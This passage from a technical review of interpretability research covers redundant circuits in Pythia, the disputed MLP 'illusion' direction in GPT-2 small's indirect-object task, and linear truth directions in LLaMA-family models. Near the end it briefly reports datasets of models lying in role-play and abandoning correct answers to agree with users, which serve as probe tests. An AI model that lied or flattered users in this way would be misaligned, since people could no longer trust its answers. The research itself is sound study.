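Africa also built circuits head by head. For prompts with one named subject, such as "Alice", a circuit of 12 of the model's 144 heads was 65% accurate, compared with 70% for the full model. With plural subjects, such as "Alice and Bob", a circuit of 23 heads reached 53%, compared with 88% for the full model. For prompts that combined several complications, it took 125 heads to reach 80%, while the full model scored 100%. Africa suggests that redundant circuits may explain why the model does well on the most complicated prompts, but didn't test this.

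These results are weak evidence for redundancy. With two verb forms to choose from, 53% is close to guessing. The base prompts all had singular subjects, so a circuit could do well on them by always favouring singular verbs. Some of the other conditions involve tense, such as "walks" against "walked", so they need more than agreement. The search also added heads one at a time, so it could miss heads that help only in combination.

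Parallel routes are better documented in Pythia-1b, where two heads contributed at step 2,000. In the trained model one head dominates, though L15H2 still has a small effect. The degree of redundancy may vary between models, so a search for a single head that writes the direction will be more successful in some than in others.

### Whether a direction can outlast the heads that write it

If one head takes over from another, the direction might stay the same. Suppose two heads write amounts a and b along a direction d. A later neuron with input weights w receives (a + b)(w·d) from them. If a falls and b rises by the same amount, the neuron's input doesn't change, and neither does the output. Researchers who looked only at the heads would see a new circuit, even though the total written along d was the same.

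The takeover in Pythia-1b must have been a little more complicated than this. The three neurons in the final circuit that favour the correct verb are all in layer 14. They can read what L13H7 writes and convert it into a verb form, but they can't read what L15H7 writes, because layer 15 comes later. When L15H7 led the circuit, at most the last layer's neurons could process its output before the model computed its logits, so it must have affected the verb scores more or less directly. The two heads therefore don't need to write along the same direction, and there is some reason to expect that they don't.

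More may have stayed the same at the subject. Most of the neurons that mattered at step 18,000 still mattered at the end, and many changed only the head through which they acted. Yao and colleagues didn't compare these neurons' output weights, but if those also changed little, the direction at the subject could have persisted while a different head began to read it.

In a preliminary analysis of the finished model, Yao and colleagues found that a single dimension captured subject number at each layer, but this dimension appeared to shift between layers as MLPs wrote more information about number. Comparing the number direction across training would therefore mean using the same layer and token position each time.

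The published data don't show whether the direction outlasted the head that first wrote it, because Yao and colleagues fitted the one-dimensional channel only at the final checkpoint. A direct test would be to fit a direction in the residual stream at step 5,000, when L15H7 was still the main head in the circuit, and then patch along it at later checkpoints. The direction would have outlasted L15H7 if patching along it at step 143,000 still changed the verb about as well as patching along a newly fitted direction.

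## Name position in the indirect-object task: a direction that changes the output without being used

In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced the circuit that handles the sentences about Mary and John. A year later, Makelov and colleagues fitted directions to the same task, so they could compare each direction with a mechanism that researchers already understood. One direction, in the residual stream, matched the circuit. The same method found another in an MLP layer with no apparent role in the task, and that direction also pushed the model towards the wrong name. This result started a dispute about what directional patching can show.

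### Where the model writes and reads the position of a name

In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", "John" is the subject, which appears twice, and "Mary" is the indirect object, which the model should predict. GPT-2 small gives the indirect object a higher logit than the subject in 99.3% of such sentences, and the difference averages 3.56.

The circuit has three main steps. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has appeared before. Four S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 then attend from the final "to" to the second "John" and write a signal into the residual stream at "to". Finally, the Name Mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend from "to" to the earlier names and copy them. The S-Inhibition signal enters the Name Movers' queries, so it affects where they attend, not what they copy from each position. It reduces their attention to "John", and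 on average 59% of their attention goes to the correct name.

Such a signal could identify the repeated name ("ignore John") or its position ("ignore the second name"). According to Makelov and colleagues, it mostly identifies the position. The two names can appear in either order, so name position has only two values, and one direction could represent it. The obvious place to look for that direction is the residual stream at "to" after layer 8, once the S-Inhibition heads have written the signal and before the Name Movers read it.

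The MLP in layer 8 is a much less likely place. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did the task well when they knocked out any single MLP other than the first. (Knocking out all the later MLPs together did destroy the ability.)

### Three directions for name position

Makelov and colleagues derived one direction from the circuit itself. An attention score is the dot product of a query and a key. If we ignore layer normalisation, a head's query is W_Q x, where x is the residual stream at "to", so the difference between its scores for the first and second names is

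(k₁ − k₂)·(W_Q x)

where k₁ and k₂ are the keys at the two names. The gradient of this difference with respect to x is W_Qᵀ(k₁ − k₂). It points in the direction in which a small step shifts the head's attention most. The researchers averaged the gradient over many sentences and over the three Name Movers.

They found the other two directions with DAS, which uses no information about the circuit and optimises a direction only for its effect on the output. One is in the residual stream after layer 8. The other is in the hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP, which are 3,072 neuron values. The MLP's output matrix turns these into a 768-dimensional vector, which is added to the stream. They trained DAS on two sentence templates and tested it on a third, with new names, objects and places.

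Each test patched between two prompts that differed only in the order of the names, so a successful patch makes the model favour "John". The table gives the fall in the logit difference, where 100% means the average difference drops to zero. In the sentiment experiments, the same drop counts as 50%. The last column shows how often the model predicted the wrong name.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
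| --- | --- | --- |
| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| MLP: whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP: DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |

The residual-stream results fit the circuit well. The DAS direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the gradient direction, compared with about 0.03 for two random vectors, and the S-Inhibition heads write along the DAS direction. Together with the effect on the output, this is good evidence that the model uses the direction.

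The MLP results look paradoxical because replacing all 3,072 values made the model slightly more confident in the correct name, but replacing one number, the projection onto the DAS direction, removed almost half of the logit difference. This second replacement lowered the odds in favour of "Mary" from about 33:1 to about 6.5:1.

### How part of an activation can have more effect than the whole

A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation varies with the concept, but no later component uses it. The second coordinate affects the output but is zero on all ordinary inputs. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction disconnected and the second dormant. Let the base activation be (−1, 0), the source activation (1, 0), and the output the second coordinate, which is 0 for both.

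Now patch along d = (1, 1)/√2. The projection is −1/√2 for the base and 1/√2 for the source, a difference of √2, so the patch adds √2 d = (1, 1):

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The output changes from 0 to 1, although no ordinary input ever produces a 1 in the second coordinate.

| What is patched into the base | New activation | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
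| The first coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The projection onto (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| The projection onto (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |

The diagonal direction combines the first coordinate, which differs between the prompts, with the second, which affects the output. If the direction is cos α times the disconnected direction plus sin α times the dormant one, the change along the dormant direction is proportional to cos α sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees. A search that maximises the effect will therefore mix the two about equally. The MLP direction that DAS found has a disconnected part of length 0.65 and a remainder of length 0.75.

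In an MLP, researchers can calculate the disconnected part exactly. Each MLP output matrix in GPT-2 small maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, so its null space, the set of directions it maps to zero, has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the total. The directions perpendicular to the null space form the row space. Changing an activation only within the null space can't affect anything later in the model.

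### Checking the direction in the MLP

The example suggests two checks. Patching along the direction shouldn't have a much larger effect than patching the whole activation, and the effect should survive when researchers remove the disconnected (null-space) part of the direction and rescale the rest to length one. The MLP direction fails both checks. Removing its null-space part reduces its effect from 46.7% to 13.5%.

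For the residual stream, the second check needs some knowledge of the circuit, because every direction there can affect at least one later head. Makelov and colleagues therefore kept only the 192 dimensions that the queries of the three Name Movers read. The DAS direction's effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%, and the gradient direction's from 111.5% to 106.5%.

Other measurements support this interpretation of the MLP result. Projections onto the null-space part of the MLP direction separate the two name orders much better than projections onto the row-space part. What the MLP adds to the stream along the gradient direction depends only weakly on name order on ordinary prompts, but after the patch it depends strongly on it, with the opposite sign.

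Makelov and colleagues also repeated the search in an MLP with random weights. They fed it the same input as the real MLP, ran DAS on its hidden activations, and added the resulting change in its output to the real MLP's output. The direction they found lowered the logit difference even more than the one in the trained MLP. Random weights can't have learned anything about name position, so the direction must exist because of where the MLP is. The MLP reads a residual stream that contains the signal, so its hidden activations vary with that signal, and its output matrix can write along any direction in the stream. They expect to find similar directions in most MLPs between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it. This problem is worse for searches that allow non-linear mappings.

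Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. Patching along a direction in an MLP could make the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared when they removed the null-space part or patched the whole MLP activation. This may explain why ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to an MLP's output matrix, also works in layers that don't seem to store the fact. They show that ROME's edits are approximately equivalent to interventions along one direction, so an edit could create a new pathway without changing any stored fact.

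### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They think these directions are real facts about how networks represent information, and that a good method should find them. They object to the null-space check, to the idea that the network has one correct description, and to the experimental evidence.

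They point out that ordinary inputs vary along null-space directions too, so a direction the model uses will usually have a null-space part. To show that the check can reject such a direction, they use a toy network from Makelov and colleagues' own paper, with hidden activations (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The third neuron carries the signal, so (0, 0, 1) should count as a good direction. Its row-space part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector retains only 20% of the effect.

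That figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Rescaled to length one, the vector becomes (0, 2, 1)/√5. The difference between two inputs x and x′ then has a projection of (x′ − x)/√5 onto it, and each unit along the vector changes the output by √5, so the patch has 100% of the effect. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the vectors and claim that this makes the problem worse, but in this network rescaling removes the problem.

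But in the same network, a misleading direction can pass both checks. Makelov and colleagues give (1, 1, 0)/√2 as their example of such a direction. It passes the first check because patching along it changes the output from x to x′, exactly as patching the whole hidden activation does. It passes the second because the network has only one output, so its row space is a single line, and any direction not entirely in the null space becomes (0, 2, 1)/√5 once its null-space component is removed and the rest is rescaled. A direction that fails the checks is suspect, but passing them doesn't establish that the model uses it.

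What it means for the model to "use" a direction is debatable. If we rotate the coordinates of the hidden layer, (1, 1, 0)/√2 becomes the axis that carries the signal, and other axes become disconnected or dormant. Wu and colleagues compare this with the formula x − x + x, which copies x in two different ways. The two diagonal directions in the earlier table similarly have effects of 1 and −1, so the activation can be described as having no effect on the output or as having two effects that cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no definition of a true explanation that would settle this. They consider cancellation unlikely in GPT-2, because the random MLP gave the same result and because nearly every MLP along the path would need to contain such a pair. They also argue that heads and MLPs do different kinds of work, which is a reason not to choose coordinates that mix them.

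Wu and colleagues regard the MLP result as a failure to find anything, because the patch made the model predict the wrong name only 4.2% of the time. They report success rates of around 85% in other work with DAS. They also warn that the logit difference can exaggerate an effect. If a patch lowers a model's probability for its preferred name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the prediction stays the same. The model in this example is nearly undecided, however, while GPT-2 small starts out strongly preferring the correct name.

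Their experiments also show why a component with a low success rate may still matter. When they fitted a direction to each layer-8 head separately, every head had a success rate of 0%, including the S-Inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10. Together, those two reached less than 20%. Several components can share a signal, so that changing any one alone rarely changes the prediction.

The objection to the experiment on facts is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained each of those directions on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source prompt's answer, and it may not work for any other fact. The name-position experiment doesn't have this problem because its test sentences were new.

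Wu and colleagues repeated the name-position experiment and got almost the same success rates, 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. The rate rises from 11% at layer 8's input to 48% at the output of its attention block, which fits the role of the S-Inhibition heads. The two teams agree that attention heads supply the signal in layer 8, that DAS can find it in the residual stream, and that directions like the one in the MLP will be common.

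Whether to call such a direction an illusion depends on what a researcher claims about it. The patch does control the logits, so there is no illusion in claiming only that. But researchers usually patch a model to learn how it does the task by itself, and it would probably be wrong to conclude from this patch that GPT-2 small uses the layer-8 MLP to track name position.

### Why the search for a large effect inflates it

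Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, show that a dormant pathway is an extreme case of something more general. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. As in the estimate for sentiment, patching along d changes the output by roughly (d·w)(d·Δ). Patching the whole activation changes it by roughly w·Δ. If we divide the space into perpendicular directions, the effects of the directions add up to the effect of the whole. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together push the output back. The largest effect that any single direction can have is

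½ (w·Δ + ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖)

and the direction that achieves it lies midway between w and Δ. In the earlier example, Δ = (2, 0) and w = (0, 1), so the whole activation has no effect and the best direction has an effect of 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz also give a milder case, with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The whole activation has an effect of 1, and so does the direction of Δ, but the direction midway between Δ and w reaches 1.207.

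By this reasoning, the rest of the MLP activation in GPT-2 small contributes about −55%, since −55 + 46.7 is roughly −8. The DAS direction in the residual stream also has a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%), so even a direction that matches the circuit can have an inflated effect. The gradient direction, which was not optimised for its effect on the output, does not have a larger effect than the whole activation. For subject number in Pythia-1b, the gap is smaller (70.9% against 67%).

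Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to DAS's training objective. They trained DAS on 90 tasks in 14 models of up to 32 billion parameters, first at the output of the last layer, where patching the whole activation is equivalent to swapping the prompt. With its usual objective, which rewards a higher probability for the source answer, DAS exceeded the effect of the full swap in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of task and model. When they trained it to match the effect of the swap, it typically came within about 3%.

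In six small models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that patching along the DAS direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations in the residual stream, each a single token position at one layer. Makelov and colleagues had recommended looking for directions in the residual stream because they expected fewer misleading results there. At 4,300 locations, patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence, but patching along the DAS direction did. The median of these effects was 4% of the effect of swapping the prompt, but a tenth of them were above 43%. Many of the inflated effects arise because the patch makes later heads attend more to the patched token. Freezing the attention weights removed 58% of the total excess.

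One way to avoid this is to find subspaces without optimising for the output. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a method that divides activations into subspaces that carry as little information about each other as possible. In the two-dimensional example, the projections onto (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 are always equal, so each determines the other, and the method shouldn't choose them. The method makes dormant pathways less likely, but independence doesn't prove that the model uses a subspace.

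### Finding the circuit from the answers

The gradient direction came from a known circuit. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, work in the opposite direction and use a direction to find the circuit. They run each possible answer, such as "Mary" or "Bob", through the model by itself and subtract the two activations at the last layer, which gives a vector r. Next, they run two contrasting prompts and record how much the output of each component c changes. Its score is

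S_c = Δo_c · (W_cᵀ r) / ‖r‖

where Δo_c is the change before the component's output matrix W_c is applied. The score measures how much more the component writes along r on one prompt than on the other. A similar calculation with queries, keys and values estimates how much each component influences later ones.

In GPT-2 small, this method and a gradient-based one both pick out heads in layers 9 to 11. The Name Movers' scores depend mainly on their queries, as expected if the position signal reaches them through those queries. Saurez and colleagues conclude that circuits and steering directions are two views of the same structure. To support this, they used directions from emotion words to steer the heads their method selected. The text had the intended emotion 69.8% of the time, compared with 53.1% when they only instructed the model.

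These results don't show that the model uses a direction for name position. The vector r distinguishes "Mary" from "Bob", whichever comes first in the sentence, so it is best suited to finding heads that write the answer. The S-Inhibition heads act a step earlier, and to find them the method has to estimate connections between components. It estimates these only at the final token position and ignores layer normalisation. The steering experiment tests whether a direction can change the output, and the direction in the MLP can also do that.

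### Applying the checks to the sentiment direction

Tigges and colleagues found the sentiment direction in the residual stream, partly with DAS, so the same questions apply to it. The table compares their results with the checks.

| Check | Result for sentiment |
| --- | --- |
| No larger effect than the whole activation: film reviews, Pythia-1.4b | Narrowly failed (109.8% against 100%) |
| No larger effect than the whole activation: adjective and verb, GPT-2 small | Passed (54.8% against 75%) |
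| No larger effect than the whole activation: ablation at commas, Pythia-2.8b | Passed on accuracy (a loss of 18 points against 19) |
| The effect transfers to different text | Passed, but with a smaller effect (47.0% on the Treebank) |
| The effect survives removal of the part that the reading heads ignore | Not tested |
| The direction resembles the gradient of the reading heads | Not tested |
| Known heads write along the direction | Not tested |

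The figure of 100% in the first row comes from Tanyel and Ayvaz. They report that the code for the sentiment study patches every token position in a layer, and patching whole activations at every position reproduces the source run exactly. The excess of 9.8 points must therefore come from the choice of direction. It is small, and the difference-in-means and k-means directions, which nobody optimised for their effect, stayed well below 100%. These weaker results are in one respect better evidence than the DAS result. (When researchers patch only some positions, they have to measure the effect of the whole activation instead of assuming 100%. In Pythia-410m, patching whole activations at just the adjective and the verb gave about 120%.)

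Ablating the sentiment direction throughout Pythia-2.8b reduced accuracy on the Treebank from 100% to 62%, but this doesn't rule out a dormant pathway either. In the two-dimensional example, removing the projection onto (1, 1)/√2 changes (−1, 0) to (−0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5). Both outputs were 0 before, and each moves toward the opposite class. If other components supplied the correct answer, this shift would work against them, and accuracy could fall even though the model never used the direction. The comparison at commas is better evidence against a dormant pathway.

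The missing tests are feasible, since Tigges and colleagues already know that heads 10.1 and 10.4 in GPT-2 small read sentiment from the adjective and the verb. For sentiment, the relevant matrices would be those that compute the value vectors, rather than the queries as for name position. Researchers could keep only the part of the sentiment direction that changes those matrices' output, rescale it to length one and repeat the patch. If most of the 54.8% remained, a dormant pathway would be a much less plausible explanation.

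## Truth of statements: a direction read at the end of the sentence

Sentiment and subject number come from particular words, such as "horrible" or "keys", and attention heads can copy them from there. The truth of a statement doesn't come from any single word, so to judge "The city of Chicago is in Canada", a model has to combine "Chicago" and "Canada" with what it learned about Chicago in training. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for the result of this computation in Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They found a direction that separates true statements from false ones and used it to change whether the models judged statements true, but they didn't trace the components that compute a statement's truth value.

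### Where the models store the result

Each of their main datasets follows one template, so its statements differ in little besides truth. One set contains statements about the locations of cities, another has 354 translations of Spanish words, and a third has 1,980 comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". Additional sets contain statements with "not" inserted or pairs of statements joined with "and" or "or", so the researchers could fit a probe on one kind of statement and test it on another.

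A direction that separates true from false statements could represent plausibility instead of truth, because true sentences are usually more probable too. In the 70B model, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log-probability was 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish words, but −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" the highest probability of any country. Marks and Tegmark also collected ordinary text that ends in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, to fit a direction for plausibility alone.

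To find which activations to examine, they started with a prompt that contains two labelled examples and ends with "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:", for which the correct answer is "FALSE". They then replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the answer "TRUE". In the 13B model, three groups of activations moved the answer towards "TRUE". The first was at the name of the city. The second was at the end of the prompt, where the activations already encode the answer. The third was at the last token of the statement and the full stop after it, similar to the sentiment that Pythia stores at commas.

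This doesn't yet show that the full stop holds a truth value, because a patch from the Toronto prompt also carries over which city the statement named, and the comparison of "Toronto" with "Canada" could happen in later layers. The 7B and 13B models show storage at the full stop for both cities and Spanish words, but the 70B model shows it only for cities.

### Difference in means and logistic regression

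Marks and Tegmark fitted their probes to the residual stream at the full stop, which is the same token in every statement. When they used the last word instead, the largest differences between statements sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether they were true or false.

Their preferred direction is the difference in means, θ, which they don't rescale to length one. They turn it into a probe in two ways:

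Pr(true) = σ(θ·x) for statements from a new dataset

Pr(true) = σ(θᵀ Σ⁻¹ x) for new statements from the same dataset

Here σ is the logistic function, x is the activation minus the dataset's mean, and Σ is the covariance of the activations around their class averages. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to truth.

For example, suppose truth lies along (1, 0) and an unrelated feature varies widely along (0.6, 0.8), adding noise to the projection onto (1, 0). A classifier can avoid nearly all of this noise by using (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the unrelated feature but about 37 degrees from the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression also finds the direction Σ⁻¹θ if both classes have Gaussian distributions with the same covariance. Multiplying θ by Σ⁻¹ therefore produces a good classification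 boundary, but θ remains the better estimate of the direction along which truth varies.

### Making a model treat false statements as true

The researchers tested whether this difference matters when the directions are used to control the model. Each prompt contained two labelled Spanish translations, then an unlabelled one and the words "This statement is:". The researchers added a vector to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it at the end of a true one. The vector was θ for difference in means, and for logistic regression it was the probe's direction, scaled so that adding it would raise the average false statement's probe score to that of the average true statement.

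They measured the gap P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). For false statements, the effect is

(gap after the intervention − gap for false statements) / (gap for true statements − gap for false statements)

At 100%, the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels genuinely true ones.

| Direction fitted on | Method | 13B: false to true | 13B: true to false | 70B: false to true | 70B: true to false |
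| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cities | Logistic regression | 13% | 19% | 55% | 99% |
| Cities | Difference in means | 77% | 90% | 58% | 89% |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | 33% | 52% | 61% | 100% |
| Cities and negations | Difference in means | 85% | 97% | 81% | 95% |
| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | 28% | 27% | 61% | 96% |
| "Larger than" | Difference in means | 71% | 79% | 67% | 101% |
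| "Larger" and "smaller" | Logistic regression | 7% | 13% | 54% | 102% |
| "Larger" and "smaller" | Difference in means | 26% | 53% | 66% | 103% |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 5% | 8% | 18% | 46% |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 70% | 54% | 68% | 27% |

A direction fitted on statements about the locations of cities changed whether the model labeled statements about Spanish vocabulary true or false, so it must represent more than a city's identity. Difference in means and logistic regression classified the Spanish statements about equally well. But in the 13B model, when both methods were fitted on true and false statements, difference in means had 1.9 to 5.9 times the effect of logistic regression. In the 70B model, their effects were much closer, and logistic regression sometimes had the larger one.

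The c² approximation from the sentiment experiments gives a rough estimate of the mismatch. In the 13B model, the effect of the direction fitted on cities falls from 77% to 13%, which is 0.17 times its original value. If later layers read exactly along θ, this ratio would correspond to a cosine similarity of about 0.41, or an angle of 66 degrees.

The last row of the table casts doubt on the claim that the direction represents truth, because a direction fitted on text with no truth value closed 70% of the gap in the 13B model. Marks and Tegmark point out that truth and probability are almost perfectly correlated for the Spanish statements, so this test can't separate them. The direction fitted on cities and their negations is better evidence, because probability correlates positively with truth in one half of that data and negatively in the other. It also had the largest effect in the 13B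 model. Repeating the intervention on negated Spanish statements would be more decisive.

There are two further reasons for caution. First, according to the paper, the researchers changed every activation in the group they had located, which covers two token positions and several layers. These changes can add up in the residual stream to a much larger shift than the natural difference between true and false statements. Second, in the 70B model, the interventions worked on Spanish statements even though patching had not found the result stored at the full stop. The model may store it at the last word, which the interventions also changed. Or the direction may control the answer for these statements without the model normally using it, like the MLP direction for name position.

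### Why a probe can reverse on negated statements

A probe fitted on statements like "Paris is in France" can fail when someone inserts "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this with two directions. They approximate an activation as

a = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

where μ is the dataset's average, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general direction t_G always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does the same for affirmative statements but points the opposite way for negated ones.

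If all the training statements are affirmative, p is always +1, and the probe can't distinguish the two directions. It learns their sum, t_A = t_G + t_P. The last two columns of the table show the dot product of a − μ with t_A, assuming that t_G and t_P are perpendicular.

| Statement | τ | τp | Lengths: t_G = 1, t_P = 2 | Lengths: t_G = 2, t_P = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris is in France (true) | +1 | +1 | 5 | 5 |
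| Paris is in Egypt (false) | −1 | −1 | −5 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Egypt (true) | +1 | −1 | −3 | 3 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | +1 | 3 | −3 |

The probe works on affirmative statements in both cases. On negated ones, it gets every answer wrong when t_P is longer and every answer right when t_G is longer. More generally, moving from a false negated statement to a true one changes the activation by 2(t_G − t_P), and

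(t_G − t_P)·(t_G + t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

so the sign depends only on which direction is longer. If they have the same length, the probe is at chance.

The τp column also suggests what t_P might represent. It is positive whenever Paris appears with France, with or without "not", so it gives the truth value of the sentence with "not" deleted. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models may represent a "close association", like the one between Paris and France, before they represent truth.

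Bürger and colleagues tested their account on LLaMA3-8B at layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart. They scored each direction by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and a value near 0 means the order is reversed. The general direction, t_G, reached 0.98 on affirmative and negated statements together, while t_P was close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. After they averaged out variation unrelated to truth, the first two principal components explained over 60% of the variance and closely matched t_G and t_P.

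So one direction is enough to classify both affirmative and negated statements if the training data includes both, although describing how the activations vary takes two, at least at that layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and in later layers t_G dominated. A probe fitted on affirmative statements followed this change. Its classifications of negated statements were almost perfectly reversed in layers 4 to 10, then recovered in the middle layers. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure reflects a transition inside the model, not a fixed property of how it represents truth.

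Other models show a similar reversal. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. A general direction reached 0.954 on negated statements. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the directions for statements about cities and for their negations start out opposite, then become perpendicular and eventually align.

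### Topics, tasks and newer models

Truth probes transfer well between simple facts on different topics. Bürger and colleagues trained their classifier, which uses t_G and a separate direction for polarity, on five of six topics at a time. It was 93.9% accurate on the topic left out, and logistic regression was 94.6% accurate. The classifiers differed more on 104 answers that LLaMA3-8B gave in role-play scenarios, about half of them lies. Bürger and colleagues' classifier was 93.8% accurate on these answers, difference in means 90.5%, and logistic regression 79%.

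Probes seem to transfer better to negations in more capable models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes succeeded on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in its instruction-tuned version. But Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, and they used only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12. A later layer might have given a better result, because Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P about equally strong at layer 12 in the instruction-tuned version. In a control with random weights, the same probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on one topic, compared with 1.0 in the trained model.

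Truth is harder to read from the activations when judging a statement takes several steps. Poulis and colleagues wrote statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe fitted on these statements reached 0.82, so the activations do contain the answer, but a probe fitted on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on them. A probe fitted on sums with one operation, such as "37 + 15 = 52", transferred well to simple facts (0.96 at layer 25) but poorly to sums with two or three operations. The tasks with more steps also use longer sentences, which could account for some of the decline.

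Instructions change the direction too. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple facts, the new probe directions were almost perpendicular to the old ones. The position of a falsehood may also matter. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) reports that probes transfer well to short conversations that end in a lie but less reliably to other formats, and that a fixed closing phrase helps. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) tested a direction fitted on arithmetic on sets of statements that refer to each other. The direction separated true from false answers with an AUROC of 0.69–0.85 when the statements had a definite truth value, and 0.44–0.51, near chance, when they were circular. A truth direction should fail on circular sets because they give it nothing to detect.

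In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison, on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They tested statements whose truth depends on definitions, observation, logic, a work of fiction or ethical standards. Probes fitted on any one of these types worked on the others, but largely failed (AUROC about 0.55) when the model gave up its original answer to agree with a user.

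They also failed when the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, scoring 0.55. In that dataset, true statements count as lies because the user expects falsehoods. A probe for literal truth should therefore score close to 0, and a probe for honesty close to 1. The score of 0.55 suggests that these probes measure neither cleanly.

A probe fitted on all the datasets together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that general and specialised truth directions coexist, but their steering experiment gives little evidence that the model uses the general one. They steered Llama-3.1-8B and measured the change in the log-probability of the right answer to a factual question minus that of a wrong one. Specialised directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These shifts change the odds by about 5% and 7%, far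 less than the effects in LLaMA-2. However, Marks and Tegmark changed the model's verdict on a statement it had already read, while Ying and colleagues tried to change which fact the model recalled.

Even for classification, a single direction can do much worse on mixed data than a probe that can use the whole activation. Vicidomini compared the two in Qwen2.5-1.5B. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, the direction scored 0.938 and the probe scored 0.989. On a mixture of two harder datasets, the direction scored 0.638 and the probe scored 0.841.

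### What a circuit would have to add

A circuit for these verdicts must carry out at least four steps. Patching and steering show where some of the information is, but not which heads and neurons process it.

| Step | Evidence | Still missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bring the subject and the claim together | Patching affects the answer at the city's name and at the end of the statement | The heads that move the information |
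| Compare the claim with the stored fact | A worked-out mechanism in a toy model | The heads and neurons that do this in a large model |
| Account for "not" | t_G overtakes t_P in the middle layers | The components that detect "not" and write t_G |
| Turn the result into "TRUE" or "FALSE" | Adding the direction changes the answer | The heads that read the direction |

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained the toy model in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* on sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, as in "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". In each sequence, the attributes are either both correct or both random, so detecting whether the first is correct helps the model predict the second.

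A single attention head makes the comparison. From the subject, it adds the stored attribute and subtracts the subject itself. From the stated attribute, it adds the subject to which that attribute belongs and subtracts the attribute. For "France, Paris", the head's output is

(Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0

if all the coefficients are equal. For "France, Tokyo", it is (Paris − France) + (Japan − Tokyo), and nothing cancels. Activations are therefore shorter after a true statement. Layer normalisation rescales them to a common length, which magnifies whatever else they contain, including the prediction of the next attribute. In this model, a linear probe can separate true from false only after the normalisation.

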